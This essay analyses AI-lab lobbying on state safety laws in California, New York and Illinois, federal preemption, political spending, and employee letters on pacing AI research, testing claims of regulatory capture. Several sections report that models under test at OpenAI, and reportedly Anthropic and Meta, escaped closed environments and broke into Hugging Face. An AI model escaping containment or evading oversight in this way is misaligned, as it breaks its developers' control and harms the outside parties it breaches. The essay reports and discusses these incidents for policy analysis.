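OpenAI proposed a different route in a letter to Newsom on 11 August. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, says that OpenAI had already committed to both. The proposal would have spared the company most of the new work. It would also have given the public less information because, as Wiener's office notes, European law has companies disclose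 their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 makes them publish. The final law is narrower, allowing the state to accept a federal rule as a substitute if that rule is at least as strict.

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could follow more easily. OpenAI was therefore trying to reduce its own obligations without adding to anyone else's.

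Accounts of the other labs conflict. Government Technology puts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Project Liberty's technology policy newsletter says that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and that most industry executives stayed neutral and did not publicly oppose the bill. Both could be right, since a company can lobby in private without registering a position. Meta called the law "a positive step" at the signing, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, but legislators had already removed the audits and most of the penalty, which made the law easier to support.

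Trade associations did oppose SB 53 on the record. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. The joint letter from the latter three contains the closest thing to a request for an entry barrier in the fight over the bill. They wrote that "SB 53 should focus on model risk, not developer size" and objected that the $500 million threshold left out small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek.

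If legislators had agreed, the law would have burdened small rivals of the associations' largest members. The associations had some good grounds for the request. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size, and Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message. The associations may also have expected a wider bill to draw more opposition. The legislature kept the exemption, which the one lab that publicly supported the bill had praised.

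### OpenAI asks for more

Eleven months after SB 53 was signed, OpenAI asked California to toughen it. In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a *Politico* report that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. This may be partly because the bill was narrowed in 2025. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that caused financial damage, which might have included a break-in at another company, but the final law requires death or injury.

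OpenAI now wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, how these requirements would affect competitors. Kimura thought the cost of extra staff and technology could become a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might still be needed.

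OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and had delayed research. It had therefore already done much of the work that the law would require of others, so this request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything OpenAI asked for in 2024 or 2025. But Kimura was worried about start-ups, and SB 53 requires little of a start-up until its revenue passes $500 million. His argument works only if California also extends the new duties to smaller companies. The competitors that would face the new duties at once are the other large labs. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, so they probably had their own reasons to adopt the same safeguards. OpenAI may also have wanted to repair its reputation, and a public request would be enough for that even if the legislature ignored it.

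### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, on 12 June 2025. Its authors were Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats. (New Yorkers call such legislators "sponsors", and the state has no exact match for California's outside sponsors.)

RAISE was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue. It also barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that unions, start-ups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. The Tech Oversight Project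 (2025), an advocacy group, helped organise a letter supporting it from more than 150 parents to Governor Kathy Hochul.

Most of the visible opposition came from groups representing several companies. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the bill. The National Law Review reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, did the same. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, warned that the bill would undermine New York's place as a centre of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had focused their state lobbying spending on bills like RAISE.

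The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York that year. Transformer also counted more than $100,000 that the network spent on digital ads against RAISE and other bills. A smaller campaign by technology companies and universities cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached over two million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

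Bores said he had shown an early draft to the leading AI companies a year before, and that some had responded in detail. He said Californian venture investors offered no such comments and then paid to have the bill killed. Bores has a stake in the dispute, but his account matches the spending records in one respect, since the largest sums Transformer traced came from an investor's group, not a lab.

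Anthropic did not support RAISE at first. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had no official position on the bill, and worried that it was broad enough to endanger smaller companies. That worry was reasonable for some AI bills, but odd for RAISE because it had a $100 million threshold.

A New York governor may agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second one changing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the legislature replaced its whole text with that of California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) attributes the changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 to lobbyists, who had argued that companies needed the same rules in every state.

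The compromise of December 2025 started from SB 53 and added to it. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, even if they only have good reason to believe one has occurred. They must describe their precautions in detail, and a new state office will oversee them. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also reports that the bill's sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the threshold based on computing costs, which was replaced by one based on revenue.

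The new threshold matters for the entry-barrier reading. A lab can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything. Transformer gives Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example. The original bill would have covered such a newcomer and, City & State notes, Chinese developers with lower revenue. An incumbent that wanted to burden new competitors should have defended that clause. The lobbyists instead asked for the bill to match California's law, which exempts newcomers from its main duties.

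Companies were friendlier to RAISE once Hochul had a deal. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law. Tech:NYC (2025) had said in June that RAISE and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI", but in December it called the alignment with California "a positive step". None of them conceded much by saying so, since the largest labs already had to meet most of the same duties in California.

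### Illinois: three bills and two labs

The split between labs was easier to see in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic each backed a different bill. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did over $1 billion of property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

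Suppose a lab publishes its plan but carelessly skips a test for help with biological weapons, and someone uses the model in an attack that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could try to show that the lab had been careless, but under SB 3444 they would have to prove that it had meant to cause the harm or had knowingly ignored the danger. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calling the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

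PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a change in tactics, from fighting strict bills to promoting a lenient one. This support is a clearer example of attempted capture to weaken regulation than OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because the bill would have removed a legal risk the company already faced.

Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card", even though the bill would have shielded Anthropic too. The company risked little by opposing it, though. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and opposing it made a competitor look bad. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury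 or severe emotional distress. That liability would have applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would probably have affected Anthropic less, because ChatGPT has far more young users than Claude.

SB 315 became the main bill instead of either of these. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored the Senate version of a similar child-protection bill, announced it on 13 May after talks that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that she changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in those talks. Both companies supported SB 315. Anthropic also supported the stricter House bill, HB 4705, which kept the rules on children.

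SB 315 follows the laws of California and New York, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both states. The audit requirement starts in 2028, to give the auditing industry time to develop. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

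The bootleggers-and-Baptists account looks more plausible here than in 2024, when it lacked a bootlegger. Two leading labs backed a rule that campaigners wanted, and Capitol News Illinois reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard. But the threshold exempts small companies from the audit, so the audit gave the two labs little advantage over newcomers. They gained more when three large states adopted nearly the same rules and the House bill's stricter provisions disappeared. OpenAI calls this way of reaching a national standard through the states "reverse federalism".

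### Washington and the power to overrule the states

A company that dislikes fifty different state laws can also ask the federal government to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, and Morgan Lewis, in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), expected this to encourage more state bills.

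By August OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz, also argued for blocking them. Amodei had argued in the *New York Times* that June against a ten-year ban on state rules, saying that the technology was moving too fast and that Congress had nothing to replace them with.

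All the labs, including Anthropic, say they prefer a single federal law, but they differed over what the states should do until Congress passes one. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by signing an order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. Bores claimed to have beaten an attempt by Trump and his donors to stop the law. Illinois then went ahead with its own bill, SB 315. While the legislature was debating it in May 2026, Trump was talking of a second order on AI, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

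Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), written two days after Pritzker signed, describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework created without federal action. When OpenAI asked that August for SB 53 to be extended, it assumed that California's law would survive. Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, which will give the federal task force another law it could target.

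In 2025 OpenAI wanted the federal government to stop the states from making separate rules, and in 2026 it wanted the states to adopt the same rules. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because either would spare OpenAI from having to follow different rules in different states. The difference matters more to the public, because a federal ban on state rules with no federal standard would have left the labs with almost no specific duties, while the three state laws impose some.

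### Election money

The companies and their investors also spent money on elections. *California's newly signed AI law* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two separate super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that the super PAC's early targets included Bores, who was running for Congress.

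OpenAI expressed support for RAISE while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against one of the law's authors. He gave his own money, and the gift does not prove that the company's support was insincere. But a critic who counts donations by Anthropic's staff as Anthropic's influence should also count Brockman's as OpenAI's influence.

In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because the money came from the company, it was a more direct form of influence than Brockman's gift. The donation was about a tenth of what Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly pledged. Pledged money may not all be spent, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many advertisements voters saw.

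The industry split in its campaign spending much as it had over the bills. Investors and Meta paid to elect opponents of strict state laws, while Anthropic paid to elect supporters. If the safety movement were merely an arm of the large labs, those labs' leaders would have been funding both sides of the same elections.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode was then sponsoring SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had registered its support for the bill.

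OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with him. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics.

OpenAI may reasonably have asked whether its opponent in the lawsuit was paying the groups that supported him, but it is harder to see why messages to legislators about a state bill would answer that question. OpenAI's motive remains disputed. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs and safety groups form a single interest group, because OpenAI would not have needed a court's help to find out who was behind groups it controlled.

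### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was the first American AI company to announce it would sign. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

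The labs therefore split differently in Europe. Meta, which had the most open-weight models to defend, was the only one to reject the code outright, while Anthropic was among several that signed. A month after the code appeared, OpenAI cited its signature to Newsom as a reason California need not impose separate duties. A lab may thus use its support for one set of rules to argue against another.

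### The cases together

A dash means that none of the works cited here gives a position. It does not prove that the company was silent.

| Case | Safety groups | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Support | Seeks changes, then cautious support | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| SB 53, 2025 | Support | Support | Seeks changes | — | Accounts conflict; welcomes it at signing | Oppose or seek changes |
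| RAISE as first passed, June 2025 | Support | No official position; concerned about breadth | — | Oppose, through Tech:NYC | Oppose, through Tech:NYC | Oppose |
| RAISE as signed, December 2025 | Support | Support | Support | — | — | Tech:NYC welcomes it |
| Federal block on state laws, 2025 | Oppose | Opposes the ten-year ban | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | — | Signs | Signs | Signs | Refuses | — |
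| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | — | Oppose | Support | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Support audits | Support | Support | — | — | Lobbyists urge uniform state rules |

Labs took different sides in five of the eight cases. In four of those, all except the European code, Anthropic was closer to the advocates than OpenAI was. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, but it did so only after legislators had narrowed the bill. It also had doubts about RAISE while that bill was still strong.

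The pattern has exceptions. In Europe, Meta was isolated from the other labs. OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the final version of RAISE, and then a bill in Illinois that was stricter than the earlier ones. In August 2026, OpenAI went further and asked for duties that SB 53 does not contain. Neither a fixed ranking of the labs by their attitude to regulation nor a theory that treats them as one bloc would have predicted that.

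## When have labs and safety groups asked for the same thing?

Labs and safety groups have signed the same statements and sometimes asked for the same rules, though they mostly disagreed about bills that would have bound the labs. These agreements are the best evidence for critics who allege regulatory capture. The oldest and strongest evidence dates from May 2023, nine months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047.

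### A licence and a statement

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government might adopt "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a threshold of capabilities (BigDATAwire, 2023). He also recommended a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Senator Richard Blumenthal said afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

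A licence can be a very effective entry barrier, because a newcomer without one cannot operate at all, however good its product. The agency that decides what applicants must prove will also probably consult the companies that already have licences. Two weeks later, an AI researcher argued in The Conversation that licensing would protect OpenAI, Google and Microsoft from small competitors. The researcher quoted Emad Mostaque of Stability AI as saying that licences "are a kinda moat", and cited a memo, apparently leaked from Google, warning that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. If competitors could copy ChatGPT from published research, as the researcher claimed, OpenAI had a reason to want legal protection.

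Altman's choice of threshold strengthens the suspicion. He told the senators they could define the regulated models by computing power but said he preferred a test of capabilities, according to The Washington Times (2023). When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities worried him, he was reluctant to answer. The first draft of SB 1047, the version closest to an entry barrier, had a similar test that could have caught firms with little money. There is also a good safety reason for such a test, because a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

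On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. AI professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leader from Meta did. The center wrote in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

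The people who signed the sentence were not, by signing it, asking for a licence, an agency, a test or a law. Critics who treat it as a demand for entry barriers have to rely on other evidence, usually Altman's testimony. That inference is fair for Altman, who testified and signed the sentence within two weeks, but not for Hinton or a pandemic researcher.

### What became of the licence

Fifteen months after asking for licences, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that did not require them. The bill offered a good part of what OpenAI would have wanted if its main aim had been compulsory safety rules for powerful models. OpenAI said the risks from such models were a federal matter, which was at least consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency.

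The explanation looks weaker after May 2025, when Altman testified to the Senate again. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. He was speaking to members of Congress, which alone could create the federal agency he had once wanted. That summer, OpenAI was pressing the federal government to block state rules.

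Altman may have come to think that the risks were smaller or that competition with China mattered more. He may also have expected in 2023 that Congress would do nothing, so that OpenAI could earn goodwill by asking for a licence without becoming subject to one. Wei and colleagues heard a similar complaint about companies in general, that they favour regulation more in public than in private. Either way, OpenAI did not keep pursuing the licence. A company that wanted one for its commercial value would have had more reason to ask in 2025, when cheap open-weight models from DeepSeek and others were competing with its products.

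### Was the extinction warning a company strategy?

Some Western critics think that companies used the warning to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. The article begins with American tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method. In 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, false information and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives made these problems look small by talking about the end of civilisation, and presented themselves as the only people who could control the technology.

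Kayser-Bril points to a change in what officials talked about. Neither a 2016 American government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse as a risk of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. According to Kayser-Bril, von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message was working.

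In Kayser-Bril's theory of weakening capture, labs warn of catastrophe to escape strict rules. This conflicts with the version Chinese writers took from Andrew Ng and David Sacks, in which labs give such warnings to get strict rules. A company could want strict rules on the most advanced models and loose ones on discrimination, but a critic who claims this should be able to show that the company supported the strict rules once a legislator had drafted them.

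The sequence of events doesn't establish the cause either, because von der Leyen could have taken the warning from Hinton and Bengio as easily as from Altman. Kayser-Bril writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but a nonprofit published it and many academics signed it. The Fudan analyses also left out safety nonprofits, so the omission is not unique to Chinese writers. Kayser-Bril adds that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. That is a fair complaint about Elon Musk, but Amodei never signed that letter.

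The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that the people who warn most loudly of existential risk, whatever their motives, have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because their warnings make AI sound immensely powerful and so attract investors and customers. The warnings also encourage the idea of an arms race with China and reduce policy to a choice between going faster and going slower. As a result, nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms, struggle to be heard.

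A campaigner who has never taken money from a lab could have all these effects, so showing that safety groups are independent of the labs doesn't answer AI Now's argument. But the institute doesn't show how much of the investment would have come anyway. It also relied on the view that AI systems were much weaker than the warnings implied, citing a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. The researchers may be right about general AI, but loss of control has been harder to call a distraction since OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026.

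The journalist Garrison Lovely had answered an earlier form of these arguments in late 2024. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served the big technology companies, their leaders would be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and of their current leaders, only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta also fought binding rules proposed in California. Lovely concluded that most of the industry wanted to keep regulating itself.

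This is a good reply to the claim that big technology companies as a group invented the warnings of extinction. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose heads did give such warnings. Lovely found that Altman warned of extinction less as his company grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and a blog post he wrote in September 2024 did not mention extinction. Lovely takes the early warnings as sincere. But the change is also consistent with Altman using fear to attract money and staff, then dropping it when it threatened to bring regulation. Lovely accepts that some people may have exploited the fear in this way.

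The industry's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the entry-barrier theory but not against Kayser-Bril's, since a company that warns of extinction to avoid regulation would also oppose a strict bill. The bill's origin is harder to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's theory. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, and less than a year later its lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. If lab heads signed the statement to avoid regulation, they publicly backed a group that soon pushed to regulate them.

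### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a joint request to the US government. They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

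Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it eleven months earlier. Yet Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

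Anthropic's staff were heavily overrepresented among the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list made by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By a rough estimate based on LinkedIn profiles, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

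This letter has a stronger commercial reading than the usual one about barriers to entry. Suppose, with invented figures, that three labs each spend $50 billion a year on training because each is afraid of falling behind the other two. If all three cut to $30 billion, each saves $20 billion and keeps its rank. A lab that cuts alone saves the same amount but loses customers. The labs therefore need someone to enforce the cut on all of them, and competition law makes a private agreement risky. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

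The argument for a safety agreement has the same structure. A lab that is careful alone falls behind its competitors, so the labs need someone to hold all of them to the same rules. Tang Erseng's suspicion that the labs wanted a treaty to save them money therefore deserves to be taken more seriously than most versions of the capture charge. The wording of the letter cannot refute it, but the terms of an actual agreement might. A safety agreement would cover dangerous work such as automated research, let outsiders verify it, and leave companies behind the frontier free to catch up. An agreement that also limited sales or kept prices up would look like a cartel.

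Scott (2026), writing for the left-wing news site Truthout, complains that the letter does not say who decides when development must slow, or what stops the largest labs from writing rules that smaller competitors cannot meet. Scott accepts that many signers may be sincere and says that the largest labs could gain this advantage without a secret agreement. Officials will depend on the labs for expertise, Scott argues, and expensive testing and reporting duties may then exclude universities and small developers. These fears about a future law are reasonable, but the employees asked for tools to pace work at the frontier, and few universities do such work.

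Critics also accused the signatories of bad faith. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The letter already contains an answer to him, since a lab that stopped alone would lose customers without stopping its competitors. That answer applies less to smaller steps, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks every lab spends too little on safety and would gain by spending more.

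In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, says that he signed the statement because he agrees with it and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. His account is some evidence of sincerity, since he doesn't run a lab. But a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance also contains sincere people, so we can't infer from the signatories' sincerity whether their employers would profit.

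### Groups that wanted more

Several safety campaigners welcomed the letter but did not consider it enough. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, another nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the people he had talked to wanted only the option to pause, not an actual pause. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, said it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to AI systems that were not clearly aligned with human intentions.

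Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it "decent by the standards of 2024", but thought it understated the danger. He disliked the word "pace" and doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain a machine that was improving itself. He wanted the employees to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this wording but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop".

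That is probably right, given how much the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan was better than panicking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Both could sign because the letter did not commit them to a particular rule.

In September, the legislators who had led the work on three state AI laws called on the labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked the government to begin, though one prominent signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, had already said he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for Washington.

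### The open-weights letter

Four days before the employees' letter, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter supporting open-weight models. More than 270 had signed it by 3 August, according to Scott. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development.

These requests would also benefit the companies that made them. As She Zongming noted, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta all have commercial reasons to favour open models. In the second letter, companies ask for public money and fewer rules, which fits weakening capture rather than an entry barrier. A critic who suspects the pacing letter because leading labs might gain from it should be equally suspicious of this one.

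The programmer Simon Willison observed that Anthropic was "notably absent" from the open-weights letter. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it, but their employees signed the pacing letter. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". OpenAI sells closed models but supported the open-weights letter, and Altman was also discussing tools for pacing with the White House.

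Someone can hold both positions, wanting today's models to be open while fearing automated research. Scott suspects a commercial motive, with the same corporation profiting from wide adoption of ordinary models while keeping control of the best ones. That would fit OpenAI and Google fairly well, but it fits Anthropic badly because Anthropic refused to join the part of the bargain that promotes adoption.

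### Does support fall as rules become binding?

The table arranges six requests roughly by how much they would have bound a lab, starting with the least.

| Request | What a lab would have to do | Labs | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nothing | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign; Meta's leaders do not | Center for AI Safety organises it |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Nothing yet | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it; some Google and Meta staff sign | Two nonprofits help organise it; Soares wants more |
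| SB 53, 2025 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI seeks another way to comply | Sponsor it |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The same, and pay for a yearly outside audit | OpenAI and Anthropic support it | Had pushed for audits in other states |
| Altman's licence, 2023 | Get permission from a new agency | OpenAI proposes it, without a bill | — |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Hold back unreasonably dangerous models; face lawsuits | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose it; Anthropic cautiously favours it after amendments | Sponsor it |

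For bills up to the end of 2025, the labs' support falls as the duties grow. OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement, asked California to let it comply with SB 53 by other means, and opposed SB 1047. Anthropic went further than OpenAI each time but wanted SB 1047 weakened first. The licence proposal is the exception, but it never became a bill that OpenAI had to support or oppose. There are only six cases, and the requests also differ in date and in whether a state or the federal government would act.

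The pattern weakened in 2026. Both companies supported the compulsory audit in Illinois, and in August OpenAI asked California to add duties to SB 53. Both companies also backed two California auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Support for auditing in general is hard to interpret, because an audit may be voluntary or compulsory, and a lab that passes may or may not receive legal protection. The Illinois law is a better test because its audit is compulsory.

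In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, moving back towards Altman's position of 2023 and closer to groups that had wanted binding rules all along. The call also suited OpenAI's interests, because it had complained for two years about separate state laws, which a national law could preempt. It would be a concession if the federal law included outside audits and a power to stop releases, since these would bind OpenAI more tightly than the state laws do. But a federal law that only required disclosure could free the company from the audit required in Illinois.

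Hassabis and Amodei had made their own proposals in the summer. Axios reports that Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, at first voluntarily. A tester that depends on the companies for its income is clearly at risk of capture, whatever Hassabis intends. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a release, which is stricter in one respect than the final SB 1047, because that bill didn't require any agency to approve models in advance. But these proposals were made only in essays and posts. In 2024 the public didn't learn what Anthropic would accept until it sent the legislature its amendments. Congressman Ted Lieu has connected the pacing letter with a proposed "kill switch" bill, which could make the labs show what they would accept now.

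The labs may have had good-faith reasons for supporting stricter rules less. A detailed bill contains more to disagree with than a one-sentence statement, and Fei-Fei Li, who did not run a frontier lab, also opposed SB 1047. The safety groups, however, moved toward stricter rules. They sponsored SB 1047, the most binding bill in the table, and Soares objected that the pacing letter asked for too little. If these groups had been acting for the labs, their support should have weakened where the labs' did.

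## How independent of the labs are the safety groups?

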